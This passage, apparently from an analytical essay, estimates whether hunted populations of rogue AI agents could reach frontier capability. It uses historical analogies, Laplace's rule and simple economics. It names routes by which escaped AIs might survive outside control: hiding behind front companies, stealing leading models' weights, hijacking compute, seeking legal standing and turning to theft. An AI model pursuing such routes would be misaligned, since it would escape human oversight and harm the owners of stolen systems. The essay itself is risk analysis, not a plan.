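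A rogue population could also hide behind a lawful company. From 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss firm that sold encryption machines to more than 100 countries, and most customers did not learn this for decades. If a rogue population secretly controlled a company, nobody would be hunting it and the first premise would be false. Crypto AG's owners already had government money, but the population would still have to raise several hundred million dollars for a training run, probably from investors who would want to know who was in charge. This possibility might raise the estimate from 5% to 8%.

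Sanctioned states can acquire advanced weapons despite being excluded from markets. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006 and an intercontinental missile in 2017. But it has territory, an army and about 26 million people, and its first bomb came 61 years after the American one. It is a useful comparison for a population of rogue AIs that a government shelters, but it should not change the 5% figure for a population without a sponsor.

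These adjustments overlap, since a population hidden behind a front company is also one that nobody is hunting. Adding them up would exaggerate their effect.

### How much the failures prove

Few hunted groups have seriously tried to reach the frontier, so their failures are weak evidence. A simple way to allow for this is Laplace's rule of succession. After s successes in n attempts, it estimates the chance that the next attempt will succeed as

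(s + 1)/(n + 2)

After five attempts and no successes, the rule of succession puts the chance that the next attempt succeeds at one in seven, or about 14%. It would take 18 failures without a success to bring the estimate down to 5%. The rule assumes that nothing else is known about the task, but much more is known here, especially about the cost of compute. A reader who chose 5% partly because of that cost need not change it, but one who relied only on history should raise the estimate to about 14%.

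The bias in the surviving evidence matters more for the worrying argument, because famous survivors are a poor guide to how long a typical group lasts. Correcting for it might lower the estimated chance of survival from 50% to 40%.

The second premise is also true partly by definition, because a hunted group that wins becomes a government. The Bolsheviks were a hunted party before they took power in Russia in 1917, and the state they founded tested an atomic bomb in 1949. The Chinese Communists took power in 1949, after years of fighting the previous government, and tested a bomb in 1964. Both built their bombs with the resources of a state, so neither is a counterexample. But they show that a hunted group that survives can eventually catch up if it first takes power.

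An AI population might not need a revolution for this. In *Rogue Replication Timeline*, a movement of humans and AIs campaigns for AI rights, 20% of people support legal rights for AIs, and some countries welcome the extra labour. Agents with legal standing in one country could sign contracts and rent data centres openly. The Soviet Union took 32 years to get from revolution to a nuclear bomb, and China took 15, so this objection adds perhaps one percentage point over five years, though it should add much more over several decades.

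A single success could also matter more than many failures, as Danzig's comparison with Russian roulette suggests. This does not change the estimate for any one population, but the chance that at least one succeeds rises with the number that try. If each has a chance p and there are N independent populations, it is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If each of 50 rogue AI populations had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 40%. But populations that run the same open-weight model would share the same weaknesses, so their chances would not be independent. If all 50 always succeeded or failed together, the chance would still be 1%. The actual figure would lie between 1% and 40%. So even if the argument from precedent is right that nearly every population would fail, the chance that one succeeds could still be too high to ignore.

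### Theft and competition

Even if history is a good guide to human groups, the third premise may fail. A shortage of skilled workers would mostly not limit a rogue AI population that wanted to train a frontier model, though money, chips and the difficulty of hiding a large data centre still would.

Theft could let rogue AIs avoid the need for training. A commenter on Segerie's post asked why agents that were good at hacking couldn't steal the leading companies' progress. This happens in *Rogue Replication Timeline*. At first the rogue AIs can improve themselves only by retraining and by writing better software around the model. *What if Agent-4 breaks out*, a companion piece by the same author, treats these early AIs as too weak to matter much. In the timeline, copies of a leading company's model reach the black market in 2027, and most of the rogue AIs switch to it.

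Human groups have had no equivalent of a stolen AI model, which can be copied as many times as there are chips to run it. The Afghan rebels, for example, could fire a Stinger missile but could not make another. Stealing models would still not keep a rogue AI population level with the frontier for long, because developers would keep improving their models between thefts.

If catching up includes running a stolen copy of the best model for a while, the 5% should rise to something like 25%, because stealing a file is far easier than training a model. The chance of building a model as good as anyone's would hardly change, but agents running a stolen frontier model could do much more harm than agents that only had older ones.

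Another commenter suggested that agents might steal more compute than the AI companies have, perhaps more than 90% of the internet if they were good enough at hacking. However, most computers on the internet cannot run a leading model. Those that can are valuable enough to rent out, so their owners would probably notice if somebody took them over. This possibility should barely change the 5%.

The worrying argument also has a weakness, because a rogue population might not be able to earn enough to keep running. A third commenter expected lawful companies to run large numbers of self-improving agents before ownerless ones became viable. Competition between these companies would push the price of an agent's work down towards the cost of its compute. *The Agentic Clusterfuck* adds that a company could start a new worker for less than it costs a lone rogue AI to keep itself running. Crime might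 not help the rogue AI either, because cartels and hostile intelligence agencies would use their own agents.

Suppose a company pays 80 cents an hour for a chip because it buys in bulk, and charges 85 cents for an hour of an agent's work. A rogue agent that pays $1 an hour for the same chip loses 15 cents an hour if it matches the company's price. Unlike a cocaine trafficker, it would have no large profit margin to absorb the extra cost. Such competition might lower the 50% chance of survival to 40%.

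In this example, a rogue agent could break even by stealing 15% of its compute. Competition could therefore push surviving populations of agents towards theft, which would give the owners of the stolen machines a reason to hunt the agents down.
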